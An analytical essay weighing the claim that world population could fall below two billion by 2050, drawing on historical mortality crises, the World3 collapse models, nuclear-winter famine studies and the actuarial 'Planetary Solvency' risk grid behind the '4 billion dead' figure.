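Pollen can't show how many people died, and the study had too few sites to include the Low Countries or central and northern England. Its results also conflict with written records in places. For example, Jedwab and colleagues list Spain among the countries with high mortality. But if half of a region's farmers had died, its harvests would almost certainly have been affected, so a toll of 50 per cent for all of Europe is probably too high.

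Jedwab, Johnson and Koyama (2022) found in *Pandemics and Cities* that European cities took up to two centuries on average to regain their pre-plague populations. London made up most of its early losses within a decade because people moved in, which did not increase the total population. Winchester had between 5,000 and 8,000 people before the plague and 3,000 in 1377. Plague also returned repeatedly, with a severe outbreak around 1360.

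### The Americas after 1492

The indigenous population of the Americas fell by about 90 per cent in the century after Columbus arrived, the largest proportional loss known for any continent. *Earth system impacts of the European arrival and Great Dying* (Koch, Brierley and colleagues, 2019) estimates that it fell from 60.5 million in 1492 to about 6 million in 1600. If the world had around 500 million people in 1492, as is commonly estimated, the loss was about 11 per cent of the world's population over more than a century.

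Nobody counted the population of the Americas before Europeans arrived, so scholars have estimated it from the size of armies, tribute payments, the number of houses and the amount of farmland. Published estimates for central Mexico range from about 2 million to 52 million. Koch and colleagues collected 119 regional estimates, added them up in every possible combination and took the median. Half of the combinations gave totals between 44.8 and 78.2 million people.

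That range is narrower than the real uncertainty. Koch and colleagues gave all estimates equal weight, regardless of quality. Their method also pairs high estimates for one region with low ones for another, so the errors partly cancel, but they would add up if the estimates were too high everywhere for the same reason. Other published estimates of the loss run from 31 to 96 per cent, and the lowest assume a much smaller population in 1492.

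Geneticists have looked in DNA for evidence of the population collapse that followed European colonization of the Americas. *Population Histories and Genomic Diversity of South American Natives* reports an average fall of 90 per cent in effective population size, a measure of genetic diversity. *The immunogenetic impact of European colonization in the Americas* cites a study of North American lineages that found a fall of about 50 per cent among women. Effective population size is usually far smaller than the number of people and need not fall in proportion to it, so the DNA evidence confirms a severe collapse in many regions but can't establish its size.

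New diseases caused most of the deaths. Smallpox, measles, influenza and at least five others reached people who had no immunity to them. If eight epidemics in a row each killed 30 per cent of those still alive, only about 6 per cent (0.7⁸) would survive. War, slavery and forced relocation made the epidemics deadlier. Too few healthy people remained to harvest crops or nurse the sick, and birth rates fell.

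Mexico's indigenous population did not reach its lowest point until about 1650, and North America's may not have done so until the 1930s.

### The 1918 influenza

The influenza pandemic of 1918 to 1920 killed between 17.4 million and 100 million people, or 1 to 5.4 per cent of a world population of 1.8 billion, by the estimates collected in Our World in Data's *The Spanish flu* (2020). Most of the victims died within four months in the autumn of 1918, according to *Reviewing the History of Pandemic Influenza*.

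The highest estimate of deaths in the 1918–1920 influenza pandemic, about 50 million, comes from Johnson and Mueller's *Updating the accounts* (2002). They added that the true toll might be twice that, because many countries had lost their records, never registered deaths or attributed influenza deaths to other diseases.

Spreeuwenberg, Kroneman and Paget (2018), in *Reassessing the Global Mortality Burden of the 1918 Influenza Pandemic*, made the lowest estimate of deaths from the pandemic. They calculated excess deaths for British India and 13 mostly European countries, which together had about a fifth of the world's people, and assumed the same average rate for the rest of the world. The result depends heavily on the comparison year. In their hypothetical country, where 5,800 people per 100,000 die in 1918, the excess is 2,300 per 100,000 compared with the healthiest nearby year, but only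 1,300 compared with the year whose death rate was closest to the pandemic's.

Spreeuwenberg and colleagues argue that a toll of 100 million for the 1918 influenza pandemic is impossible to reconcile with the records, because India would then have had a below-average death rate, although it is usually described as the hardest-hit country. This argument is strong against 100 million but weaker against 50 million, because their sample has little information about the poor countries where most people lived. *Birth Patterns in the Aftermath of the 1918 Influenza Pandemic in India* (Chandra, Sarkar and Rynjah, 2024) cites an estimate of 18 million deaths in the parts of India under direct British rule alone, more than Spreeuwenberg and colleagues find for the whole world. Their answer to high estimates for India is that other diseases and hunger were already raising its death rate before the deadliest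 wave arrived.

Death records can also miss most of the deaths. In Japan, estimates from these records for the 1918–19 influenza pandemic range from 257,000 to 481,000 deaths. Chandra (2013), in *Deaths Associated with Influenza Pandemic of 1918–19, Japan*, used population counts instead and estimated a loss of about 2 million people. Population counts can also fall when people move away or drop off the lists, so this method may overstate deaths.

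### Why the world total kept rising

World population was growing by about 13 million a year before the 1918 pandemic. Even by the lowest estimate, the pandemic killed 15 million people in 1918, which would have turned that growth into a small decline. According to Our World in Data, this was probably the last time the world's population fell.

Historical population tables don't show the fall. The U.S. Census Bureau lists 1.75 billion people in 1910, 1.86 billion in 1920 and 2.07 billion in 1930. Historians estimate the population only every five or ten years and fill in the years between with a smooth line, so a dip lasting a year or two doesn't appear. At the growth rate of the time, the world would have made up a loss of 2.7 per cent, or 50 million people, in about four years.

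The Second World War had even less effect on total population. *The mothers have eaten unripe grapes* mentions a toll of 80 million, or 3.5 per cent of the 2.3 billion people alive in 1940. Other estimates are as low as 50 million, partly because some leave out famine and disease caused by the war. The Census Bureau's figures for 1950 range from 2.4 to 2.56 billion, all higher than those for 1940.

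WHO's *World Health Statistics 2026* (2026) estimates that COVID-19 caused 22.1 million excess deaths from 2020 to 2023, about 0.3 per cent of the world's population. The UN estimates 18.5 million for the same years. Governments reported only 7.0 million COVID-19 deaths. Researchers have to model much of the toll because only about a third of the world's deaths reach WHO with a recorded cause.

In 2021, the worst year of the Covid-19 pandemic, 10.4 million more people died than WHO expected, an excess of 17.9 per cent. That implies about 68 million deaths in total. With some 129 million births that year, the world still gained around 60 million people. Excess death rates varied widely between countries. From January 2020 to early May 2023, deaths were 4 per cent above normal in Japan and 26 per cent in Russia, according to *Global health 2050*. WHO finds that world life expectancy in 2023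 was still slightly below its 2019 level, although women's had fully recovered.

### Births after a crisis

Births usually fall at first, even when they rebound later. In Madras, now Chennai, births dropped about 40 weeks after deaths from the 1918 influenza peaked. Chandra and colleagues found that births were 34 per cent below normal in July 1919 and 12 per cent below normal for the whole year. Researchers have found similar drops in the United States, Japan and Taiwan.

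China's official birth rate rebounded sharply after the famine, passing 40 per 1,000 in 1963, above its pre-famine level. Couples had postponed marriages and children, and most women still wanted large families. In Scandinavia, births also rose after an initial fall in 1919, but some demographers attribute the rise to the end of the First World War.

A baby boom of this kind would be smaller today. Many of the populations that recovered quickly from twentieth-century crises had a total fertility rate of five or more, compared with about 2.2 for the world now.

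### The pace of past collapses

The table compares the average pace of these crises with the pace the claim implies. The figures for the Black Death, the influenza and the war count only deaths, so the actual population declines were smaller.

| Population | Share lost | Years | Average loss per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| World, if the claim were true | 76% | 24 | 5.8% |
| Hispaniola, 1492–1508 | 85% | 16 | 11% |
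| Europe, Black Death | 40% | 5 | 9.7% |
| Central Mexico, 1519–1568 | 87% | 49 | 4.0% |
| World, 1918 influenza, highest estimate | 5.4% | 2 | 2.7% |
| The Americas, 1492–1600 | 90% | 108 | 2.1% |
| World, Second World War, 80 million deaths | 3.5% | 6 | 0.6% |

The population loss on Hispaniola (now Haiti and the Dominican Republic) is very uncertain. Koch and colleagues describe a fall from 4 million people to 60,000 as a loss of 85 per cent, but that fall would be 98.5 per cent. A loss of 85 per cent fits a starting population of 400,000, which is closer to what most scholars accept.

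Two regional disasters therefore reduced populations faster than the claim requires, but neither shows that the whole world could lose people at that pace for 24 years. The Black Death would have to strike every continent three times by 2050, killing 40 per cent of people each time, to bring today's population below two billion. If the world's population shrank at central Mexico's pace, there would still be about 3.1 billion people in 2050.

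The worst collapses also had causes that would not easily combine worldwide. Smallpox killed 20 to 25 per cent of Icelanders in 1707–09 without a conquest. In Mexico, an epidemic in 1545–48 killed about 80 per cent of the population after conquest and earlier outbreaks. No outside power could conquer the whole world, but a new disease could reach all of it, and faster than influenza did in 1918. Antibiotics would help, since many of the 1918 victims died of bacterial infections that followed the influenza.

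### What the record can rule out

No crisis since 1950 has cut the world's population by even a tenth, but 76 years is a short record. If a catastrophe large enough to make the claim true had a constant chance p of happening each year, the chance of seeing none in n years would be

$$(1-p)^n$$

If the annual chance of such a catastrophe were 3.9 per cent, there would be a one-in-twenty chance of seeing none in the 76 years since 1950. At that rate, the chance of at least one in the next 24 years would be 61 per cent. The 3.9 per cent figure is only an upper limit based on the record since 1950, which gives no reason to think the risk is anywhere near that high.

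No such catastrophe has struck the whole world since the Black Death either, which extends the record to about 675 years and lowers the limit to 10 per cent. But this calculation assumes that the risk has stayed the same. People have had nuclear weapons only since 1945 and the ability to engineer viruses for even less time, while medicine and food supplies have improved greatly.

Some philosophers add that survivors can only observe histories that left survivors. If disasters had killed everyone on 900 of 1,000 planets like Earth, historians on the other 100 would find no extinction in their past, just as they would if extinction were impossible. Humanity's survival so far is therefore very weak evidence about the risk of extinction.

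The argument is much weaker for a fall to two billion, because many of the survivors could still study the crash. Suppose that half of the 1,000 planets had crashed from eight billion people to two billion, while the rest stayed at eight billion. Only a fifth of all the people alive would live on the planets that crashed, so someone picked at random would probably live on a planet without a crash in its past. The historical record may therefore make such a disaster look somewhat rarer than it is. Philosophers disagree about whether people should reason as if they were picked at random.

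## Computer models of collapse

Some computer models project mass death by simulating its causes. One group simulates industrial growth until resources run short or pollution builds up, and the other simulates famine after a nuclear war. In nearly all their results, far more than two billion people are alive in 2050. The exceptions are a run from 1971 and the simulation of the largest nuclear war in the famine studies.

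### The feedbacks in World3

Jay Forrester, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, built World2, a computer model of the world economy, and published it in *World Dynamics* (1971). A team led by Dennis Meadows expanded it into World3 for the Club of Rome, a group of scientists, officials and business people. Their book *The Limits to Growth* (1972) presented 12 scenarios running from 1900 to 2100. According to *Towards a Cybernetic Foundation for Natural Resource Governance* (2018), the purpose was to show the effect of endless exponential growth in a world with finite resources.

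World3 treats the world as one country with five linked parts, which Nebel, Kling and colleagues (2023) list in *Recalibration of limits to growth*: population, capital, agriculture, non-renewable resources and pollution. Two loops drive growth. More people have more children, who become parents 15 to 30 years later, and more investment builds factories whose output pays for further investment. Other links hold growth back:

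1. Industry uses up resources, and the remainder costs more to extract. With half the resources left, a tenth of industrial capital goes into extraction. With 30 per cent left, half of it does.
2. Farms depend on industry for fertiliser and machinery, so harvests fall when industry shrinks.
3. Pollution takes about 20 years to have its effect, then reduces harvests and shortens lives.
4. Health services depend on economic output, and cuts to them also take about 20 years to affect death rates.

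The model calculates life expectancy by multiplying a base of 28 years by four factors:

$$e = 28 \times M_{\text{food}} \times M_{\text{health}} \times M_{\text{pollution}} \times M_{\text{crowding}}$$

The base life expectancy of 28 years applies to people with just enough food to survive and no medical care. If good food multiplies this base by 1.3 and good health care multiplies it by 1.8, with no effect from pollution or crowding, life expectancy is 66 years. If food falls to half of subsistence, its multiplier drops to 0.5. If the health care multiplier also falls to 1.4, life expectancy is 20 years. World3 sets subsistence at 230 kg of vegetable food per person a year, or about 2,200 kcal a day at the 3,500 kcal per kilogram that Nebel and colleagues use.

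The two-billion claim implies that people would live about another 13 years on average. World3 would produce this result only if a famine or pollution crisis cut the model's base life expectancy of 28 years by more than half.

Births depend on the number of children people want, the effectiveness of their contraception and a biological maximum of 12 children per woman. As industrial output per person rises, people want smaller families after a delay of about 20 years. When industry shrinks, desired family size rises again and contraception becomes less effective, so births partly offset the extra deaths. There has been little evidence for that last link since 1972, since fertility has fallen below replacement in poor countries such as Nepal and Myanmar.

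### The standard run

The standard run, also called "business as usual", keeps the relationships between the five parts as they were in the past. *Gompertz and Verhulst frameworks for growth and decay description* (2011) summarises the result. Food, industry and population grow exponentially until shrinking resources slow industry. Population keeps growing for some time because of delays, and then a shortage of food and medical care raises the death rate.

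The 1972 book printed its curves without vertical scales because the team wanted readers to focus on their shapes, not their values. In 2014, Graham Turner, an Australian researcher who has repeatedly compared the model with data, described the population in the standard run as falling by about half a billion a decade from about 2030. From a peak of roughly eight billion, that pace would leave about seven billion people in 2050 and between four and five billion in 2100. Resilience, a website on sustainability, puts the start of the decline in the mid-2030s, which would leave a little more than seven billion in 2050.

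The model's best-known other scenarios change the assumptions:

| Scenario | Main assumption | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Standard run | Past relationships continue | Collapse from resource depletion |
| Doubled resources | Twice the initial resources, with recycling | Collapse from pollution |
| Comprehensive technology | Much less pollution, higher crop yields, efficient use of resources | Population levels off, with steep declines in some variables near 2100 |
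| Stabilised world | Population, industry and resource use reach a steady state | No collapse |

Population stays above two billion through 2050 in all of these scenarios, but falls below it in an earlier run of World2. In that run, Forrester assumed that better technology cut the use of natural resources by 75 per cent from 1970. Industry then grew for long enough to cause a pollution crisis, which lowered birth rates, raised death rates and cut food production. He reported in a 1971 article that population peaked in 2030 and fell to one-sixth of its peak within 20 years. One-sixth of any peak below 12 billion is less than two billion, so this run matches the claim in both size and date.

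The match is poor evidence for the claim. World2 treats pollution as a single index, and Forrester chose its effect on deaths without data on how a whole population responds to the levels in the run. If the run were on course, pollution would now be close to causing the worst mortality crisis in history, but world life expectancy has recovered from the pandemic and is about 74 years. Forrester called the model simple, and World3 soon replaced it.

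### Comparisons with data

In 2008, Turner compared 30 years of data with the 1972 scenarios and found that the standard run fitted best. He got the same result in 2012 with 40 years of data. In *Update to limits to growth* (2021), Gaya Herrington used the 2005 version of World3 and found the closest matches in the doubled-resources and comprehensive-technology scenarios. Their results may differ because they used different versions of the model and slightly different data.

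Nebel and colleagues went further and adjusted the model to fit the data. They measured the fit of each variable with

$$\text{NRMSD} = \frac{\sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_t (M_t - D_t)^2}}{\frac{1}{N}\sum_t D_t}$$

where M is the model's value in year t, D is the observed one and N is the number of years. An NRMSD of 0.02 means that the model typically misses by 2 per cent of the average observed value. They varied 35 parameters one at a time, kept the value that gave the smallest error, and repeated the process until the error stopped shrinking.

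| Variable | Standard run | Doubled resources | Recalibrated run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population | 0.021 | 0.024 | 0.018 |
| Industrial output | 0.81 | 1.55 | 0.47 |
| Food per person | 1.06 | 0.99 | 1.11 |
| Pollution | 0.68 | 0.39 | 0.34 |
| Human welfare | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.18 |
| Weighted total | 0.33 | 0.35 | 0.27 |

The errors for industry, food and pollution are large partly because the researchers compared yearly rates of change for those variables. The recalibrated run reduces the total error by 18 per cent but fits food and human welfare worse than the standard run does. It still ends in collapse from resource depletion, with a slightly later and higher population peak.

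Some of the new parameter values are hard to accept. The share of working-age people in the labour force rises from 75 to 102 per cent, which is impossible. The delay before pollution takes effect grows from 20 years to 116. The largest change raises the average life of industrial capital from 2 years to 15, but 2 years was unrealistic, and the original World3 used 14. Allowing changes like these will improve the fit whether or not the model is right.

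Population data are almost no use for testing the three runs. All three match the past 50 years to within about 2 per cent, because they hardly differ until the peak. The UN's projections, which contain no collapse, have also been accurate over that period. A model's accuracy while population is growing is therefore weak evidence for its prediction of when decline will begin.

Nebel and colleagues, who have fitted World3 to the most recent data, write that its relationships are valid only while the variables are rising, because societies would reorganise in a collapse while the model's equations stay fixed. They also consider the timing of the peak unreliable. Only the path after the peak bears on the two-billion claim, and they advise against using that part of the model.

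The recalibrated run makes one near-term prediction, that a collapse will begin between 2024 and 2030. *A New Calculation of Global Trends. Are we Close to Collapse?*, a commentary by people who take the model seriously, adds vehicle production to the graph and finds that the expected slump had not appeared by 2025. The collapse could still begin by 2030, but the world's population is growing by 69 million a year.

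### Criticisms of the model's structure

The economist William Nordhaus complained in 1973 that Forrester's approach was measurement without data. Other economists argued that scarcity raises prices and high prices lead people to find new deposits, use less or switch to substitutes. World3 has no prices, so resources run down without any such response unless the modellers add one.

*The Limits to Growth* reports that when the model's resources were doubled, pollution caused the collapse instead. Defenders of the model argue from this that the collapse does not depend on one limit. The result shows that collapse is robust within the model, whose equations make every form of growth run into a limit after a delay. It is weaker evidence about the world, because those limits and delays are also modelling choices.

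The two limits that cause the collapses, non-renewable resources and persistent pollution, are also the hardest to measure. Pasqualino, Jones and colleagues (2015), who made an earlier recalibration, noted that available data cannot easily test the assumptions about either. Nebel and colleagues had to use fossil fuel consumption to represent all resources and the concentration of carbon dioxide in the air to represent all pollution. Nobody knows how much of the world's resources can still be extracted, and doubling the estimate changes the cause of the collapse.

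Because the model treats the world as one country, it cannot represent a famine in one region and a surplus in another, or trade between them. Critics have also objected since the 1970s that small changes in the parameters can alter the results. Herrington and Turner reply that the general pattern matters more than particular values. That is a reasonable defence of a warning about growth, but not of the claim that there will be fewer than two billion people by 2050, which depends on a particular number and date.

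### Earth4All

For the fiftieth anniversary of *The Limits to Growth*, a group that included the Club of Rome built a new model, Earth4All. It divides the world into regions, includes inequality and social tension, and gives more weight to climate change. Nebel and colleagues point out that its scenarios no longer contain sharp falls in the main variables.

The group's 2023 results include two scenarios. In "Too Little Too Late", which continues current policies, population peaks at about 9 billion around 2050 and falls to 7.3 billion by 2100. In "Giant Leap", which assumes large investments in education, health and poverty reduction, it peaks at about 8.5 billion around 2040 and falls to about 6 billion. Both declines come mainly from fewer births.

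Neither result is extraordinary to demographers. "Giant Leap" most closely resembles SSP1, in which population also peaks at almost 8.5 billion, though ten years later. But "Giant Leap" is already difficult to achieve, because the world would pass 8.5 billion in 2029 at its present rate of growth, and births would have to fall very quickly for population to peak at that level. "Too Little Too Late" is about 0.7 billion below the UN's medium projection for 2050. By the scaling used earlier for births, fertility would have to average about a fifth less than the UN expects, starting now, to produce that difference.

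The model behind the most famous warning of collapse therefore has a successor that leaves between eight and nine billion people in 2050.

### An abrupt carrying capacity

*Global population crisis scenarios predicted by a general nonlinear dynamical model* (2025) reaches a more dramatic result with far less detail. Its physicist's approach is to fit a curve to total population, without ages, births or deaths. For the years since 1970, the curve is

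$$N(t) = N_{1970}\, \exp\!\left[\left(\frac{t}{72.7}\right)^{0.85}\right]$$

where t is the number of years since 1970. Starting from 3.7 billion people, it gives 7.9 billion for 2023, close to the actual figure. A second equation adds a limited carrying capacity. If that limit took full effect immediately, the world would lose four billion people in 29 years.

About four billion people would then remain in 2052, twice the claimed maximum. The calculation does not show that the limit exists at today's population or that it would act all at once. The first curve is also unreliable as a forecast because it does not account for falling fertility. Continued to 2050, it gives about 11 billion people, well above the UN's medium projection.

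### From soot to famine

Nuclear war could kill billions of people through famine, even if most of the world's people were never bombed. Lili Xia and colleagues linked climate, crop and fishery models to estimate how many would starve, in a 2022 study in *Nature Food*. Several of the same researchers give the results in *How fear of nuclear winter has helped save the world, so far* (Robock, Xia and colleagues, 2023).

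The chain begins with burning cities. Fires produce soot, which the researchers measure in teragrams (Tg), or millions of tonnes. Some of the soot rises into the stratosphere, above the clouds, where rain can't wash it out. Sunlight heats the soot and lifts it higher. In simulations of a war that puts 5 Tg there, the amount falls by a factor of e, about 2.7, every seven years:

$$S(t) = S_0\, e^{-t/7}$$

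About half of the soot would still be in the atmosphere after five years. That amount would cool the world by more than 1°C. With 150 Tg of soot, summer temperatures over much of the Northern Hemisphere would fall below freezing. In a more detailed climate model, the soot clears faster, but there is at least as much cooling in the first few years.

Xia and colleagues fed the changes in light, temperature and rain into a model of maize, rice, spring wheat and soybean harvests in each country. They also estimated losses from pasture and fisheries. According to a Rutgers University release, *Nuclear war would cause a global famine and kill billions, study finds* (2022), average calorie production falls by 7 per cent within five years after the smallest war and by about 90 per cent three to four years after the largest.

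To turn calories into deaths, the researchers assumed that international food trade stops, that stored food runs out within months, and that each country keeps as many people as possible alive on 1,911 kcal a day. Everyone else gets nothing. In simplified notation:

$$\text{deaths} = \sum_c \max\!\left(0,\; P_c - \frac{K_c}{1911}\right)$$

P is a country's population and K is the calories it has available each day. A country of 100 million people with 1,000 kcal per person per day could feed 52 million adequately, and the other 48 million would die. Sharing the food equally would be worse, since nobody can live on 1,000 kcal a day for long.

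### Deaths by amount of soot

The study's death tolls are out of 6.7 billion people, the 2010 population of the countries it covers. The last two columns convert them to today's world population of 8.3 billion in different ways.

| Soot (Tg) | Weapons | Killed directly (millions) | Without food after two years (millions) | Survivors today if the same number die (billions) | Survivors today if the same share die (billions) |
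|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 | 27 | 255 | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| 16 | 250 | 52 | 926 | 7.3 | 7.1 |
| 27 | 250 | 97 | 1,426 | 6.8 | 6.4 |
| 37 | 250 | 127 | 2,081 | 6.1 | 5.6 |
| 47 | 500 | 164 | 2,512 | 5.6 | 5.0 |
| 150 | 4,400 | 360 | 5,341 | 2.6 | 1.2 |

The first five wars are between India and Pakistan. In the last, the United States and its allies fight Russia, with attacks on China as well.

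Food supply determines the number of survivors, so subtracting the deaths from today's population is misleading. That subtraction leaves 2.6 billion people after the largest war, which is above the threshold. If harvests had not grown since 2010, the 1.6 billion people added to the total would also have nothing to eat. Harvests have in fact grown roughly in line with population, so the last column is the better estimate. If the famine figure already includes people killed by the explosions, about 1.7 billion would survive instead of 1.2 billion.

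A nuclear war that put 150 Tg of soot into the stratosphere could therefore make the two-billion claim true, if the study's assumptions hold. Wars with up to 47 Tg leave at least five billion people, too many for the claim to hold. A straight line between the last two rows reaches the claim's 76 per cent loss at about 130 Tg, but the true threshold is probably somewhat lower because deaths rise more steeply at first.

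Survivors would be concentrated in the Southern Hemisphere. Robock and colleagues expect Argentina, Australia and New Zealand to grow enough food for their own people, while the United States, Russia and China lose more than 90 per cent of their populations. CBS News' *Nuclear war between the U.S. and Russia* also lists Brazil, Uruguay, Paraguay and Oman as countries that would avoid starvation.

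The study could be too optimistic in several ways. It counts deaths only to the end of the second year, before harvests reach their lowest point. It leaves out radioactive fallout, damage to the ozone layer, and shortages of fuel, fertiliser and spare parts. It also assumes that people who receive no food do not fight those who have some.

### The dispute over soot

The result depends mainly on how much soot would reach the stratosphere. In *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, Ross (2025) reports that university scientists have generally found severe cooling after a nuclear war, while scientists at the American weapons laboratories have generally doubted it. He argues that the laboratories benefit from a nuclear strategy that severe climate effects would undermine. The university researchers have commitments too, as Robock and colleagues campaign for a ban on nuclear weapons, but neither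 side's interests are evidence of how smoke behaves.

In 2018, researchers at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory simulated a war between India and Pakistan with 100 nuclear weapons. They found that only about 0.2 Tg of soot would rise high enough to stay in the stratosphere, compared with an earlier estimate of 5 Tg. They had modelled a burning suburb of Atlanta, and critics replied that dense South Asian cities contain much more fuel. If the same 25-fold reduction applied to the largest war, the soot would fall from 150 Tg to 6 Tg, and about one person in twenty would die instead of more than four in five.

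Both sides cite real fires. Iraqi troops set more than 600 Kuwaiti oil wells alight in 1991, and the astronomer Carl Sagan, one of the scientists who introduced nuclear winter, warned that the smoke could disrupt Asia's monsoon, but it did not. The smoke blocked most of the sunlight locally but stayed below about 6,100 metres and soon washed out, as Zakhar Andreev (2026) recounts in *Fears Are Confirmed*, an article for the Russian news agency RIA Novosti. However, each well was a small, separate fire, while a burning city heats the air over a wide area at once. Robock and colleagues point out that smoke reached the stratosphere after the 1906 San Francisco earthquake and the bombing of Hiroshima, and more recently from large forest fires.

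Andreev describes a new attempt to measure the Hiroshima smoke. The bomber's navigator noted in his log at 10:52 on the morning of the attack, 97 minutes after the explosion, that the cloud was gone. Researchers have used that entry to calculate how high the smoke rose, though even an accurate estimate would cover only one city set on fire by a single small bomb.

A committee of the US National Academies reviewed the whole chain in *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025). It found large uncertainties about how much material in modern cities would burn, how fires would spread through rubble, how much soot they would produce and how much of it rain would remove. It did no modelling of its own and concluded that nobody can yet calculate precise outcomes for any given war. The committee considered climate models more reliable than models of fires and human behaviour.

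### How many weapons

The largest war uses 4,400 weapons, the same number as a scenario in Physics Today's *Environmental consequences of nuclear war*, which was based on the arsenals planned under a 2002 arms treaty. In that scenario, Russia fires 1,000 warheads at the United States and 200 at each of six other countries, and the United States fires 1,100 each at Russia and China. Robock and colleagues estimate that about 4,000 of the world's more than 12,000 nuclear weapons are deployed. The scenario uses more weapons than all the nuclear powers now have deployed, all aimed at cities and industry.

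The National Academies committee considers much smaller wars plausible. Its largest scenario has 2,000 warheads, since it expects a country to keep about half its arsenal in reserve. If soot were proportional to the number of weapons, 2,000 warheads would produce about 68 Tg, and roughly four billion people would survive. The total could be higher if the first warheads hit the cities with the most to burn, or far lower if many hit missile silos and airfields in open country.

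### Trade and new sources of food

The assumption that trade stops is pessimistic but not unreasonable. Governments often restrict food exports during shortages, and after a nuclear war, ports, banks and fuel supplies might fail too. *Cascading Disasters, Systemic Risks, and Nuclear War* (2026), a white paper from NTI, an American nuclear security organisation, argues that even a limited exchange could set off failures in food, water, power and finance far from the explosions.

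Small adjustments to the food supply would not prevent famine. The figure of 5.3 billion deaths already assumes that people eat half the crops that would otherwise feed livestock. If they also ate all the food that households throw away, the toll would fall to 5.1 billion. On today's population, that would leave between 1.6 and 2.0 billion survivors, close to the claim's threshold of two billion.

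Larger changes might help much more. Researchers linked to ALLFED, a charity that studies how to feed people in disasters, calculated in 2024 that continued trade and a rapid shift to foods such as seaweed, greenhouse crops and sugar made from wood could in principle meet the world's food needs even after 150 Tg of soot. Robock and colleagues doubt that farmers could change crops in time, because food reserves would run out within months and seeds, fertiliser and skilled labour would be scarce. The calculation covers what is physically possible, whereas the famine study assumes that almost nobody adapts. A real outcome would probably lie between them, but nobody has evidence about where.

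Most detailed adaptation studies cover places that already have plenty of food. *Mathematical optimization of frost resistant crop production to ensure food supply* (2023) looks for the best mix of frost-resistant crops for New Zealand to grow if all its trade ended. *Resilience to abrupt global catastrophic risks disrupting trade* (2025) considers growing food in and around one New Zealand city. New Zealand's yields would fall less than those of most countries, to about 39 per cent of normal in the 150 Tg case. Adapting would be much harder for countries such as China.

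### Newer studies of ozone and ultraviolet light

Soot also heats the stratosphere and destroys ozone, which protects people and crops from ultraviolet light. In 2026, Zhihong Zhuo of the University of Quebec in Montreal and her team presented simulations in which a war between India and Pakistan damages the ozone layer as much as a larger war between the United States and Russia (Le Page, 2026, *A nuclear war between India and Pakistan could destroy the ozone layer*).

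Skin cancer would kill far fewer people than the famine. *Impacts of Nuclear War on Human Health from Changed Surface Ultraviolet Radiation* (2026) estimates 5,300 to 9,800 additional skin cancer deaths in the first 10 to 15 years after a 5 Tg war, and up to 75,000 over the following century. The effect of ultraviolet radiation on crops could matter far more, but researchers have not yet measured it.

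CISAC's *The Science of Nuclear Winter* (2026), the notice for an October lecture by the atmospheric scientist Brian Toon, gives the range of published death estimates as "none to Earth's population". Toon, who helped develop the theory of nuclear winter, complains that no US federal agency has set up a research programme to narrow that range. A United Nations scientific panel expects to report in 2027 on the effects of nuclear war.

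### Conditions without probabilities

Both kinds of model assume the conditions that lead to disaster. World3 assumes a fixed stock of resources and a fixed response to pollution, and the famine study assumes a war and a quantity of soot. Neither calculates how likely those conditions are, and that likelihood cannot be found by running the models more often.

For nuclear war, the missing probability has at least three parts:

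$$P(N<2) \approx P(\text{war}) \times P(\text{enough soot} \mid \text{war}) \times P(\text{food supply fails} \mid \text{enough soot})$$

Suppose, purely to show the arithmetic, that the chance of a nuclear war by 2050 were 20 per cent, the chance that it produced enough soot (something above 100 Tg) were 10 per cent, and the chance that trade and adaptation then failed were 50 per cent. Multiplying these gives a 1 per cent chance of a population below two billion in 2050. Someone who accepts the Los Alamos estimate of soot would put the second number, and therefore the product, close to zero.

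## Expert judgement and figures with no model behind them

Some of the best-known claims that billions of people will die are not based on any calculation. They come from a table of risk categories, arguments about how many people the Earth can support, and an unexplained list on a website. Forecasters have also estimated the chance of a global catastrophe, which population projections and models of collapse do not provide.

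### The actuaries' table of deaths

Most claims of four billion climate deaths go back to *Planetary Solvency* (Trust, Saye and colleagues, January 2025), a report for the University of Exeter and the Institute and Faculty of Actuaries (IFoA), the professional body for British actuaries. Actuaries often start by supposing that an insurer has failed, then ask what could have caused it. Trust and colleagues wanted governments to treat climate change and the loss of nature in the same way, and to decide which outcomes they would refuse to risk.

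To rank outcomes, they drew up a grid in an appendix, with five levels of severity and separate columns for economic loss, deaths, climate, nature and society. Three of the columns look like this:

| Rating | Loss of GDP | Deaths | Warming by 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited | At least 1% | Over 80 million | Below 1.5°C |
| Severe | At least 5% | Over 400 million | 1.5°C, after overshooting it |
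| Decimation | At least 10% | Over 800 million | No more than 2°C |
| Catastrophic | At least 25% | Over 2 billion | 2°C or more |
| Extreme | At least 50% | Over 4 billion | 3°C or more |

Each column of the grid is a separate scale, although the bottom row puts 3°C by 2050 next to four billion deaths. In a clarification on the IFoA's *Planetary Solvency* web page, the actuaries compare the grid to hospital triage, where a very high temperature and a failing organ may both count as critical without one causing the other. They write that the figures are severity categories and should not be described as projections.

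Trust and colleagues' ratings fit this explanation. They rated today's climate as Severe, at about 1.3°C of warming, but today's mortality as Limited. They plotted expected positions in 2050 for climate, nature, society and the economy, but not for mortality, because they had found very little research on large-scale loss of life.

The death thresholds of 80 million, two billion and four billion appear to be simply 1, 25 and 50 per cent of eight billion people, and the GDP column uses the same percentages. The climate writer David Spratt, who tried to trace the numbers in *Could Four Billion People Die at 3°C?* (2026), thinks the team just copied them across. He also followed up a suggestion that they came from Climate Endgame, a 2022 paper on worst-case warming, but its lead author, Luke Kemp, denied this and said the paper contains no forecasts of mortality. An earlier version of the grid,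 in The European Actuary's *Planetary Solvency* (2024), started the Extreme category at two billion deaths. A month later the category started at four billion, and Trust and colleagues say they did no new scientific research for the report.

Percentages work well for defining categories, but economic losses are a poor guide to deaths. US output fell by about 30 per cent between 1929 and 1933. Death rates fell at almost all ages over the same years, according to research cited in *I [don’t] see dead people* (Katz-Rosene, 2026), an essay on claims of mass climate deaths.

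### How the categories became a prediction

The Guardian reported in January 2025 that there could be more than four billion deaths at 3°C or more by 2050. Media Lens, a British group that criticises press coverage, went further in *4 Billion Dead* (2026), writing that the report "estimated" at least four billion deaths. In March 2026 Roger Hallam, a co-founder of the protest groups Extinction Rebellion and Just Stop Oil, launched a campaign named after the figure. The campaign's publicity for a public call that September described the report as "predicting at least 4 billion deaths" (4 Billion Dead, 2026). Hallam says that a British court accepted the figure as an agreed fact in a trial of Just Stop Oil activists.

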